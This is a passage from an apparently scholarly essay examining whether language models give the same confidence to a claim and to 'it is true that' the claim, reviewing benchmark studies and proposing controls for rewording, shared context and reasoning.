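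| Truthmaker semantics | Only if truth adds a truthmaker | Only if they differ, and only from p to Tp | Allowed, but an outright contradiction if they do not differ | Hard to say what the extra truthmaker is |
| Topic-based semantics | Only if truth adds a topic | Only for a believer who does not grasp that topic | Excluded | A missing topic would affect every truth-ascription alike |
| Credence in wordings | Yes, like any two wordings | Allowed | Allowed | No shared beliefs across languages or paraphrases |

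## Does the mismatch survive controls on wording?

Several theories of content allow a gap between p and Tp, but a gap supports them only if it is larger than the gaps that harmless rewording produces. "Is Australia's capital Canberra?" means the same as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", but a model may be more confident in one answer than in the other. Differences that come from rewording alone are wording noise. If a model gave 0.90 to one version of the plain question and 0.72 to the other (invented figures again), an answer of 0.70 to "Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" would be no evidence of non-closure.

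As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have asked current language models about both p and Tp for a large set of claims and compared the difference in their answers with wording noise. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other aims, each of which leaves out part of this comparison.

### Changing how a question opens

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. They generated 14,320 short prompts, each with one or more premises and a question about what follows. In one, Savir is probably going to be at a party, and the model has to judge whether he might be there. The question takes one of five forms, including "Is it true that", "Is it correct that" and "Does it follow that", and the right answer is the same for all of them.

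Most of the 29 models leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" regardless of the inference. Changing how a question was negated, while keeping its meaning the same, changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. English usage may partly explain this, since "Is it not correct that...?" invites agreement, unlike "Is it incorrect that...?"

Hasan and colleagues score each model by its accuracy on questions whose right answer is "yes" or on those whose right answer is "no", whichever is lower. A model that always answers "yes" gets every "no" question wrong and so scores zero, even if its average accuracy looks respectable. Only nine of the 29 models beat chance on this measure.

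A bias towards answering "no" when asked whether a claim is true is one of the reporting habits that could produce the Canberra figures without a second belief. This bias would also make a model seem more accurate on false claims than it is, so a test that used only true claims could not be used to distinguish the bias from a loss of confidence. The benchmark doesn't establish that models have this bias about facts they already know, because it tests only what they infer from premises supplied in the prompt.

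### A negation and a rewording of it

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured an inconsistency and a difference between two wordings on the same material. They took 160 items, each of which has exactly one of three labels. In 100 of them, the system has to say whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the other 60, it has to say what a medical paper's findings imply for a research question. Call the labels X, Y and Z. For each label, Li and colleagues asked three questions:

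- Is it true that the label is X?
- Is it true that the label is not X?
- Is it true that the label is either Y or Z?

The first two answers should sum to 1, and the last two should be equal. The researchers also asked once per item which label applies.

They tested two systems: Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with publicly available weights. For Qwen, they recorded the probability of "yes" as the next token and, separately, asked the model to state a probability. The table gives the results for 480 pairs, each made up of a statement and its negation.

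| | Jev | Qwen, next token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1 of the two probabilities' sum | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average difference between "not X" and "Y or Z" | 0.060 | 0.106 | not measured |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |

Jev's violation of the rule for negation, 0.064, is about as large as the difference between its answers for two descriptions of the same event, 0.060. Li and colleagues did not use an ordinary paraphrase as a control, and they accept that part of what they measured may be sensitivity to wording. For Qwen's next-token probabilities, the violation is nearly three times the difference between the wordings, so a wording effect of that size would account for only about a third of the violation. Both comparisons are rough because getting from "not X" to "Y or Z" takes a small inference,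 so 0.060 may overstate how much harmless rewording changes Jev's answers.

A "no" to Tp does not establish denial on its own, as the 196 pairs with "no" to both show. In about four pairs out of ten, Qwen's next-token probabilities rejected both a statement and its negation. For the label "entailment", Qwen gave an average probability of 0.11 to the statement that the label applies and only 0.42 to the statement that it doesn't.

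A bias toward answering "no" could produce such a pattern. Suppose a model has a coherent credence of 0.30 in a statement and 0.70 in its negation, but its answers to both "Is it true that" questions are too low by 1.35 on the logit scale, enough to turn 0.90 into 0.70. Its answers will be 0.10 and 0.38, and it will answer "no" to both questions whenever its credence in the statement is between about 0.21 and 0.79. However, the words "is it true that" can't be the whole cause. When Qwen stated its probabilities in response to the same questions, the two sums were too high by 0.054 on average, whereas the next-token sums were too low by 0.264. The method used to obtain the probabilities can therefore matter more than the wording of the question.

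Every yes-or-no question in the audit begins "Is it true that", so none asks simply whether p. The only question without the phrase is "Which label applies?" Exactly one of the three labels applies, so coherent probabilities for them average one third, as they do when a system chooses among the labels. When each label had its own truth question, Jev's probabilities averaged 0.38, which is too high, and Qwen's next-token probabilities averaged 0.24, which is too low. This is evidence against the phrase generally lowering confidence. But a yes-or-no question differs from a choice among labels in more than this phrase, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

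More capable models may do better. Li and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed almost exactly to 1. But Hasan and colleagues point out that the study used a single prompt format, so it does not show how much the probabilities would change if the prompt were reworded.

### Questions about somebody else's belief

KaBLE, a benchmark on belief and truth, includes the question "Is it true that p?" but not the bare question. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, built it from 500 true sentences and 500 slightly altered false ones. They put each sentence into 13 templates, making 13,000 questions, and tested 15 models. The 2025 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 24 models.

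Much of the benchmark tests whether a model can keep track of what other people believe. Six templates ask whether the user, or someone called James or Mary, holds a belief that the prompt has just stated, as in "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" Three more involve chains such as "James knows that Mary knows that p". Models confirmed that the user held the stated belief 92.1 per cent of the time when it was true but only 54.4 per cent of the time when it was false, although the right answer is always "yes". These errors are about the user's beliefs, so they are not direct evidence of whether the model's own beliefs are closed under any rule.

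On the truth question, models were right more often when the prompt contained a phrase such as "I know" (92.1 per cent) than when it did not (85.7 per cent). Such a phrase changes more than the wording, because someone's claim to know something is some evidence that it is true.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found that the size of the failure depends on the verb. They asked ten open-weight models about the user's own belief, replacing "believe" with 18 other expressions. The accuracy gap between true and false claims was 28 points for "believe", 50 for "vaguely remember" and minus 14 for "seriously doubt".

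Nguyen and Salim propose that when the models are asked whether the user believes something, they often check whether it is true instead. The model mainly checked the fact in 42.9 per cent of a sample of written-out reasoning. When the claim was false, such reasoning led to the right answer only 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for other reasoning. The reversal for "seriously doubt" fits this explanation, because a model that checks a false claim will find the doubt justified and answer "yes".

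Reasoning and accuracy could both depend on some other feature of the prompt, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. For "believe" and three similar expressions, telling the models that their job was not fact checking raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2 per cent. The models could evidently report the user's belief but had been treating the request as a fact check.

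A model might similarly take the truth question about Canberra as a request to check a rumour. That explanation would be less likely if the values stayed at 0.90 and 0.70 when an instruction gave both questions the same purpose, such as labelling a map.

### Puzzles with and without the word "true"

If models had trouble with talk of truth itself, they should do better when the same problem is stated without it. Bae (2026) tested this in *Phantom Paradoxes*, using puzzles whose statements refer to one another. Suppose statement A is "B is true", B is "C is false", and C is "A is false and B is true". Whether A is true depends on B, B depends on C, and C depends on both A and B. The puzzle still has exactly one solution, in which A and B are true and C is false.

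Bae gave four open models 56 circular puzzles of this kind, each with one solution, so "inconsistent" was always the wrong answer. Each puzzle had two counterparts with the same solution. One broke the circle by replacing some references with fixed truth values. The other restated the conditions as a list of constraints on bits, without mentioning truth. The models answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often on the circular puzzles than on the versions with the circle broken, and 36.4 points more often than on the constraint lists.

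Another of Bae's comparisons is evidence against the vocabulary of truth as the cause, although the second figure seems to support that explanation. He also wrote versions of the circular puzzles and their broken-circle counterparts about switches that are on or off. The difference between circular and broken-circle puzzles was 32.1 points with switches and 29.9 points with true and false statements. Models evidently treated the circular structure as a contradiction, whether or not the statements were about truth.

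The models solved 18 per cent of the constraint lists, compared with 32 per cent of the circular puzzles and 72 per cent of those with the circle broken, so they did not understand the lists better. Restating the puzzles as constraint lists also made the models less likely to answer "inconsistent" even when that was correct. They gave this answer to 64 per cent of the circular puzzles that had no solution, but to only 16 per cent of the constraint lists that had none.

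"It is true that Canberra is the capital of Australia" contains no circle. It takes one step to get from the claim of truth to the claim about the city, as in the puzzles with the circle broken, which the models handled best. Bae's results therefore give no particular reason to expect a mismatch over Canberra. They are also a reason to try a neutral replacement for the word "true" before blaming it for a mismatch.

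Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used a control that would suit the Canberra case. They tested 12 models on 200 propositions, using sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but which nobody can sensibly assert, a puzzle G. E. Moore described in 1942. Acceptance did not rise for any model family when they rephrased the second half of the sentence or inserted other material before it, while keeping the meaning the same. They then kept the original wording but changed the situation, so that a pupil was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 points when the models reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

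The judgement therefore stayed the same under changes that should not matter and shifted under one that should. A mismatch due to content should likewise persist under every harmless rewording of Tp. Even then, the answers might come from something other than a belief about the claim. Some of the models in the experiment named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning, so they may have been applying a rule from their training text. A model trained on text about Tarski's schema could likewise give matching answers by recalling that p and Tp have the same truth value.

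### Producing a claim and judging it

People often notice a mismatch when a model writes in an essay that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then wavers when asked whether that is true. Both the wording and the task have changed, because the model is now judging a claim someone else has presented instead of producing one itself. Work on this difference goes back at least to 2023, when Xiang Lisa Li, Percy Liang and colleagues proposed checking whether a model accepts the answers it generates, which they called "generator-validator consistency".

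The two probabilities can differ without any difference in belief. A model asked to name an Australian city divides its probability among Sydney, Perth, Canberra and the rest. If it knew twenty cities and favoured none, it would produce "Canberra" with probability 0.05, yet it could be certain that Canberra is an Australian city. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) allows for this in its definition of consistency, which requires the generator to give probability only to answers that the validator accepts. Even when a question has one right answer, as with a country's capital, a model can write it as "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "the city of Canberra", and the probability is divided among these wordings.

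Training also affects the two abilities differently. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, using text that only stated the facts in various words. The models learned to recognise the right answers before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on facts about real events with limited coverage, such as the scores of older basketball games. *UQ* (2025) likewise found that, on very hard questions, the ability to judge answers grows faster than the ability to produce them.

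Davidson and colleagues also updated facts that the models had already learned. The models then produced only the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old. If Australia moved its capital to Darwin, a model updated in this way might name Darwin when asked for the capital but still answer "yes" to both "Is Darwin the capital of Australia?" and "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" Its assent to p would then remain from earlier training, and comparing it with Tp would provide little evidence about closure.

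Recognition usually comes before generation, so the research on generation gives no reason to expect a model to write confidently that Canberra is the capital and then hesitate to confirm it. To keep the difference between generating and recognizing a claim out of the test, a researcher should ask yes-or-no questions about both p and Tp, so that the model judges a given claim each time.

### Related facts instead of rewordings

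Testing one wording many times does not show how a model will respond to other wordings. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence*, found 995 questions that a Qwen model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they placed misleading material before the same questions, such as a discussion in which other speakers agreed on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent.

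They proposed judging the firmness of a belief by the model's answers to related questions, which they call its neighbours. For a target question with m neighbours, the score is

S = f₀ × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ)^(1/m)

where f₀ is the share of correct answers to the target question and f₁ to fₘ are the shares for its neighbours. For Canberra, suppose that f₀ is 0.90 and that the model answers three neighbouring questions, for instance about where Australia's parliament sits, correctly in 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 of its attempts. The geometric mean of the last three is 0.88, so the score is 0.90 × 0.88, or about 0.79.

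The score predicted how robust the answers were to misleading material. Among questions that the models had answered with perfect consistency, Xu and colleagues compared the top 35 per cent by score with the bottom 35 per cent. In one test, a Qwen model's accuracy fell by 17.6 points in the high group and 28.8 points in the low group. For a version that reasons before answering, the falls were 11.3 and 22.6 points.

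However, a low score is not a failure of closure, because the neighbours are separate facts. Someone can know Australia's capital without knowing when its parliament moved there. The misleading material also changes more than the wording, since a believer has some reason to reconsider when several speakers agree on an answer, even a wrong one. Neighbourhood consistency therefore measures whether a belief belongs to a wider body of knowledge, while the Canberra comparison needs questions that require no further knowledge.

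### Five forms of one question

A test of p against Tp should put each claim to the model in at least five forms, each in a fresh conversation. (Asking for several answers in one conversation is a different experiment.)

| Form | Question about Canberra | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim (p) | Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | Baseline |
| Truth-ascription (Tp) | Is it true that Canberra is the capital of Australia? | The comparison of interest |
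| "The case" | Is it the case that Canberra is the capital of Australia? | Similar opening without "true" |
| Quoted sentence | Is the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" true? | Truth of words, which also depends on their meaning |
| Paraphrase | Is Australia's capital Canberra? | Rewording alone |

Suppose the claim gets 0.90 and the truth-ascription 0.70. If the paraphrase also gets about 0.70, wording noise is enough to explain the drop. If only the truth-ascription and the quoted sentence get 0.70, the word "true" is the likely source. If "Is it the case that" gets 0.70 as well, the cause is something it shares with "Is it true that", perhaps the longer opening or the suggestion that somebody has doubted the claim. A question like "Could you tell me whether Canberra is the capital of Australia?" would help decide between these two explanations, because it has a long opening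 but suggests no doubt.

A model can also respond differently to the word "true" than to the same idea in other words. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) introduces statements with five parallel phrases, including "is factually true", "is factually accurate" and "agrees with the facts". Questions adapted from phrases like these would show whether a drop occurs only with one word or with any wording that asks whether a statement is right. French versions could test whether the drop persists in translation.

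If the prompt lists "yes" and "no" as options, their order also affects accuracy. When Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" from first to second place, the smallest Llama model's accuracy on true claims rose from 41 to 59 per cent, and the smallest Gemma model's accuracy on false claims fell from 79 to 60 per cent. Those shifts are about as large as the whole Canberra mismatch, though the largest Llama model's accuracy never changed by more than four points. Each question should therefore be asked in both orders and the two credences averaged.

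Models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and calculated that a coherent system with the same random variation would have shown a violation of 0.013, far below the 0.064 they found. When Bae reran 256 puzzles one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 got the same verdict, even though he always took the model's most probable next token, which should rule out randomness. Testing all five forms of a claim under the same conditions, and repeating some of the tests, would show how much of a gap comes from how the model is run.

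### Excess mismatch

The size of a mismatch beyond wording noise can be summarised in one number. Let p′ be the paraphrase and take the means over all the claims in the test:

excess mismatch = mean |cr(p) − cr(Tp)| − mean |cr(p) − cr(p′)|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, so rises and falls do not cancel out. The following credences are invented. The last two claims are false.

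| Claim | cr(p) | cr(Tp) | cr(p′) | Gap to Tp | Gap to p′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Toronto is the capital of Canada | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
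| Mean | | | | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Paraphrasing alone would produce an average gap of 0.06, which is more than half of the 0.11 gap between p and Tp. The excess mismatch is therefore 0.05. For Canberra alone, the same correction reduces the mismatch from 0.20 to 0.12.

Five claims are too few to support a conclusion. The excess ranges from 0.01 to 0.12 across them, so the mean has a standard error of about 0.02 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.11. With 200 claims and the same mean and spread, the interval would be roughly 0.044 to 0.056.

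Sampling error inflates both means in the formula because absolute differences are never negative. If a model's true credence is 0.90 under both wordings and the researcher estimates each from 100 answers, the estimates will differ by about 0.03 on average by chance. The subtraction removes most of this inflation. When the gap to Tp is large and the gap to the paraphrase is small, however, chance inflates the paraphrase mean more, so the excess comes out slightly too low. Reading the probabilities directly from the model avoids the problem.

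The direction of the differences is also worth reporting. In the invented data, the model gives Tp less credence than p for all five claims, by 0.11 on average. The paraphrase lowers two credences and raises three, for a mean change of about +0.01. A drop that affects true and false claims alike suggests that the model leans towards "no" when a question begins "Is it true that". The researcher can check this by asking "Is it false that Toronto is the capital of Canada?" A model that merely leans towards "no" will also give that question too little assent, whereas one that doubts that Toronto is the capital should readily answer "yes".

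With a threshold of 0.8 for belief, the model believes three of the five claims. It also believes the paraphrases of all three, and the matching truth-ascriptions for all but the Canberra claim. This one exception is weak evidence, because a different wording could push a credence of 0.82 or 0.88 below the threshold. A large test could compare how often credence falls below the threshold for truth-ascriptions and for paraphrases.

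The result also depends on the choice of paraphrase. An awkward paraphrase raises the second mean and can hide a real effect. If the paraphrase changes only a comma, almost any mismatch will look like an excess. Using several natural paraphrases per claim, chosen before anyone sees the answers, would leave less room to influence the result. The researcher should also repeat the calculation with "Is it the case that" in place of the paraphrase. If the excess of 0.05 then fell to zero, the word "true" would have had no more effect than another formal opening.

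## Does the mismatch survive shared context and reasoning?

Even if a drop from 0.90 to 0.70 persists under every harmless rewording, it might disappear when both questions are in the model's context, or when the model reasons before answering. People often correct themselves in this way. Someone who tells a friend that the shop is shut, and a minute later says she isn't sure it's true that the shop is shut, will usually withdraw the second remark when the friend repeats the first. She had failed to connect the two remarks, so her mistake doesn't suggest that she has unusual views about truth.

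If a language model corrects itself as readily, it seems that it had not yet drawn an inference or had not combined two bodies of belief. If it still gives Tp only 0.70 when its own answer about p is in the context and it can reason before answering, it becomes more plausible that the two sentences differ in content, or that its credences are stably incoherent.

### Explicit belief and easy steps

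Hector Levesque wanted a notion of belief suited to knowledge representation systems, which are programs that store statements and answer questions from them. The stored statements can imply more than the program has time to compute. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, therefore distinguished explicit belief, which covers what the believer actually holds to be true, from implicit belief, which also covers everything that follows from it. Hintikka's possible worlds describe implicit belief adequately, but explicit belief needs a weaker logic. Fagin and Halpern's preliminary report, *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, first extends Levesque's logic to several believers with beliefs about beliefs, and then adds awareness.

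With a threshold of 0.8, the model in the running example explicitly believes p and only implicitly believes Tp. That description is fair, but it puts Tp in the same class as a theorem that takes five hundred pages to prove. We would excuse a believer for missing the theorem more readily than for missing Tp.

In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper try to capture this difference by describing believers who are logically competent but not omniscient. They argue that existing models with impossible worlds fail to do this, so they describe what believers can infer as well as what they believe now. Roughly, if someone believes p, and q follows from p in n easy steps, then they can come to believe q by taking those n steps. Counting the steps prevents chains of easy inferences from making believers omniscient again, because a believer may well stop before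 reaching a conclusion five hundred steps away.

Skipper took a stricter view of closure in an earlier paper, published under the name Rasmussen. He held that we cannot expect the knowledge of a reasoner with limited resources to obey any closure principle except the trivial one that takes p to p. But he still expected such a reasoner to make short inferences. In his example, he knows that it is snowing and that it is cold outside whenever it snows. If he could not conclude that it is cold outside, we would doubt that he had understood one of the premises.

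The step from p to Tp is shorter than the step in the snow example, because it has a single premise. A competent believer must therefore be able to take it. On this standard a credence of 0.70 in a fresh conversation is excusable, since nothing prompted the model to think about p and Tp together. A credence of 0.70 after the model has considered both is not. (It isn't obvious what counts as a step for a language model. The network does a great deal of computation before it produces even one word, and nobody can read off from the answer whether that computation included an inference from p. A step in written reasoning is at least visible.)

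The test also assumes that the model accepts the inference. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) required this in its coherence test, counting a model's answer about B only if the model already believed both A and "if A, then B". The Canberra test therefore needs a third question, such as "If Canberra is the capital of Australia, does it follow that it is true that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" A model that answers "no" understands "true" in an unusual way, but one that answers "yes" and still keeps to 0.90 and 0.70 violates closure under known implication.

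### Forecasts in one chat and in several

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, come closest to testing what shared context does. They asked three models for the probabilities of future events, using questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions on politics, economics, technology and society. They wrote ten scenarios for each of three rules:

- Extensionality: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
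- Normalisation: the probabilities that an event happens and that it does not should sum to 1.
- Monotonicity: a more demanding version of an event should never get a higher probability than a less demanding one. One scenario asked about Russia controlling at least 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 95 per cent of Donbass.

The most relevant principle here is extensionality, which requires equivalent descriptions to be treated alike. If p and Tp are equivalent, they describe the same state of affairs, so the Canberra figures violate this principle.

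The models had to reply with a single number between 0 and 1. In one condition, Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate chat. In the other, they asked all the questions of a scenario in one chat and kept the earlier questions and answers in place. They counted every violation, however small, because a bettor could exploit any gap by raising the stakes.

In separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. In a single chat, the violation rate fell markedly for all three models and all three rules, to 10 per cent of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. So Gemini still gave unequal probabilities to at most three of its ten pairs of equivalent descriptions, and Gemma to at most one.

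The following pairs come from separate chats. The first number in each cell belongs to the first description.

| Two descriptions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 deaths from direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 / a death toll in four figures | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| Courts block restrictions on mail-in ballots before the 2028 US election / courts strike them down | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.60 |

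These gaps are at most half the size of the invented Canberra gap, and they differ in direction. Mentioning "four figures" raised Gemini's estimate and lowered the other two.

The second pair also shows a weakness in the material, since its two questions are not equivalent. A court can block a rule for a few months without striking it down, so the second event is narrower than the first. A coherent forecaster might well give it a lower probability, as Qwen does, while Gemini and Gemma wrongly give it a higher one. In another pair, one question is whether Nvidia's shares will close below $100 and the other is whether they will dip under $100 at least once, but a price can dip during the day and recover by the close.

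A bigger problem is that Filbry and colleagues sampled the answers with some randomness and did not report how often a model changed its answer when they repeated the identical question. Suppose a model has one steady credence but reports it as 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20 equally often. Two separate chats with the same wording would then produce different numbers two times out of three, and each difference would count as a violation. Violation rates above 50 per cent in separate chats could therefore occur even if the wording had no effect.

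The low rates in a single chat are more informative, because randomness alone would not produce them. Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the elementary rules of probability, and that they contradict themselves across chats because no common representation persists from one chat to the next. This explanation fits the view that belief is fragmented. But if each conversation has its own believer, the separate-chat results do not test closure, and the single-chat results show two believers that nearly always pass the test. On either reading, the results count against the view that the separate-chat gaps reflect differences in content, since such differences should not disappear because an earlier answer is still in the context.

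However, none of the ten equivalent pairs adds "it is true that" to a question, and all the events were still in the future when ForecastBench posed the questions. A model can more easily adjust a guess about a war than its answer about the capital of Australia. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 are also well over a year old, so newer models may do better even in separate chats.

### Agreement without inference

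A model with its previous answer of 0.90 in context might simply repeat it, which would remove the mismatch without any inference from p to Tp. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It measures how much a sentence in the context changes a model's later answers to questions of fact and opinion. On the opinion questions, statements that opposed the model's usual answer had the largest effect, but statements that agreed with it also had an effect, as did the model's own earlier answer.

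But copying alone cannot explain all of Filbry and colleagues' results. Repeating the previous number would satisfy extensionality, but it would satisfy normalisation only if that number was 0.50. Gemma passed nearly every test on an event and its opposite, which required it to subtract its earlier answer from 1. It therefore applied a rule to a number in its context, but this does not establish whether it would have applied the rule to a belief that was not stated there.

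For Canberra, the order of the questions can help distinguish copying from inference. A researcher could also edit the conversation to show the model giving an answer it never gave, such as 0.40 for p. The table contains invented predictions for models that each behave in only one way.

| Explanation | p, then Tp | Tp, then p, then Tp again | False answer of 0.40 for p, then Tp |
|---|---|---|---|
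| The model copies its latest answer | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.40 |
| The model infers Tp from its belief in p | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The model combines two bodies of belief | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.70, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The contents differ, or the model has a fixed habit of caution | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.90, 0.70 | 0.70 |

Copying and inference produce the same result when p is asked about before Tp, but reversing the order distinguishes them. The 0.85 figure for combined beliefs is arbitrary, because Elga and Rayo's theory implies only that p and Tp should match in a conversation that contains both.

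A real model will probably show a mixture. Even a sensible one might move a little towards the false 0.40, assuming that it had some reason for the answer. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general difficulty that only some of the information in a long interaction should change what a model believes. A number that the model itself produced a moment ago usually should not change its beliefs.

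A model's answers can also agree because it retrieves the right answer separately each time. If it retrieves the fact about Canberra for each question and answers both with 0.99, the two credences match, but the model has inferred nothing. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, make the same criticism of earlier consistency tests, in which skill at the task confounds the results. They wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so that a model cannot look consistent merely by being right. This lets them test whether its belief stays the same when they extend the context.

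Size alone did not make models more consistent on this test. Further training on code and mathematical text did, as one might expect if such text teaches a model to stay consistent with what it has already written. Yet the same training increased logical failures. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistency of belief and superficial consistency do not necessarily go together. A model could therefore keep its credence in p steady through a long conversation and still fail to infer Tp. A researcher could apply their idea to truth-ascriptions by letting the model choose the capital of an imaginary country, having it write a few paragraphs about the place, and then asking whether it is true that this city is the capital.

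### What reasoning changes

In the forecasting tests, Gemma and Gemini both reasoned before answering, Gemini at a low setting, but still gave contradictory answers in separate chats. This is less surprising given that a model reasoning about one question had no access to its answer to the other. Filbry and colleagues did not run the coherence tests on the same model with reasoning on and off, so we can't tell from these results how much reasoning helped within a chat.

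They did make that comparison for belief updating. In one task, a model played Twenty Questions about an animal. The researchers took the model's own judgements about single answers (such as how likely a penguin is to get a "yes" to "Does it swim?") and used Bayes' rule to calculate what its probabilities for the candidate animals should be after several answers. They then compared these with the probabilities the model gave, to test whether it was consistent with itself. Without reasoning, all five models gave probabilities far from the calculated ones after a few questions. The three models with a reasoning mode came much closer when they used it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

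The other task used invented proteins, each with a stated statistical profile. In one example, the model had four equally likely candidates and a single measurement. The measurement was about 29 times as probable for a protein called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, and it practically ruled out the other two, so the correct probabilities were 0.967 and 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma gave 0.643 and 0.357. With reasoning, it wrote out the calculation and got both numbers right. This looks like a clear example of an implicit belief becoming explicit through a series of easy steps.

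Written reasoning does not always record the steps that produced an answer, though. In a harder version, the correct answer required a simulation, which Gemini 2.5 Pro could not run. The summary of its reasoning still described drawing random samples, and the model then gave a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. When the researchers let it run code, it gave 0.266. A model that writes "p holds, so it is true that p" before raising its credence in Tp may have made that inference, or it may have written the kind of sentence that usually comes before such an answer.

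Reasoning can also shrink a mismatch without correcting it. If thinking about Australian cities raised the model's credence in p to 0.99 but left its habit of caution unchanged, the gap would fall from 0.20 to 0.03 even though the model had not connected the two sentences. On the logit scale, the gap would still be 1.35, so researchers who compare results with and without reasoning should report that figure too.

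### Moore's paradox and the belief of a speaker

Reasoning can even make a model's judgements less coherent, as Zheng and colleagues found in the second half of their work on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The models had mostly judged such sentences odd, and the researchers wanted to know whether these judgements came from reasoning about what a speaker would say.

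For 50 of their 200 propositions, they described 12 situations involving a speaker called Robin. In one, she has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but her fear makes her believe that it isn't. Each model played two parts. As a speaker, it rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in a given situation: that the skywalk is safe, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, and "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that". As a listener, it rated how likely Robin was to be in each situation, given what she said. A listener who reasons about speakers should only consider situations where it would itself expect a speaker to say those words.

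Most models did not do this as listeners. The most common error was to accept a situation that the same model, as a speaker, had ruled out. Without reasoning, this happened in 2 to 34 per cent of the ruled-out situations, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the rate rose in every family, by 20 to 37 percentage points, to between 27 and 58 per cent. The rate of the opposite error changed by at most 11 points. Three of the 12 models gave listener answers that matched their speaker answers in every situation without reasoning, but only one did with reasoning. In the skywalk case, several models answered as speakers that Robin, in one situation, would say the skywalk isn't safe and would never say the paradoxical sentence. The same models, as listeners given the paradoxical sentence, answered that she was in that situation.

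These results do not bear directly on closure, because "I don't believe that it is raining" is about the speaker's state of mind, whereas "it is true that it is raining" is about the truth of a claim. It can be raining without Robin believing it, but not without its being true that it is raining. A model could make every error that Zheng and colleagues describe and still give p and Tp the same credence every time.

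The written reasoning is more relevant to the Canberra case. Zheng and colleagues sorted 1,741 passages by the reasoning steps they contained. When the sentence appeared without context, 70 per cent of the passages cited a rule, either by naming Moore's paradox or by stating that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. No passage in any context contained an inference from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly assert. In the skywalk case, which makes the sentence acceptable, Claude Haiku 5.5 cited the rule every time and based its verdict on it about half the time. The researchers treat the passages as further behaviour, since written reasoning may misrepresent the computation behind an answer. Even so, reasoning could plausibly make two judgements diverge if it leads a model to apply a memorised rule to only one of them.

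### From a correction back to a belief

Suppose the model reasons for a few lines and raises its credence in Tp from 0.70 to 0.90. The correction by itself supports the claim that the model could reach Tp by reasoning, but not the stronger claim that it believed Tp all along and its first answer was a slip. In Levesque's terms, Tp was an implicit belief from the start because it follows from p, and this would be true even if the model could never have worked it out.

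Reasoning can create a belief. The protein names in the example above were invented for the test, so Gemma could not have had a credence of 0.967 in Xylocorein before it did the calculation. Conversation can also create a belief, without any calculation. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs (2026)* uses a game in which a model silently picks a number from a set and answers questions about it, while a checker looks for the first answer that conflicts with earlier ones. A player who picked 7 at the start would answer consistently, but so would a player who picked nothing, made each new answer fit the earlier ones, and could still name a number at the end.

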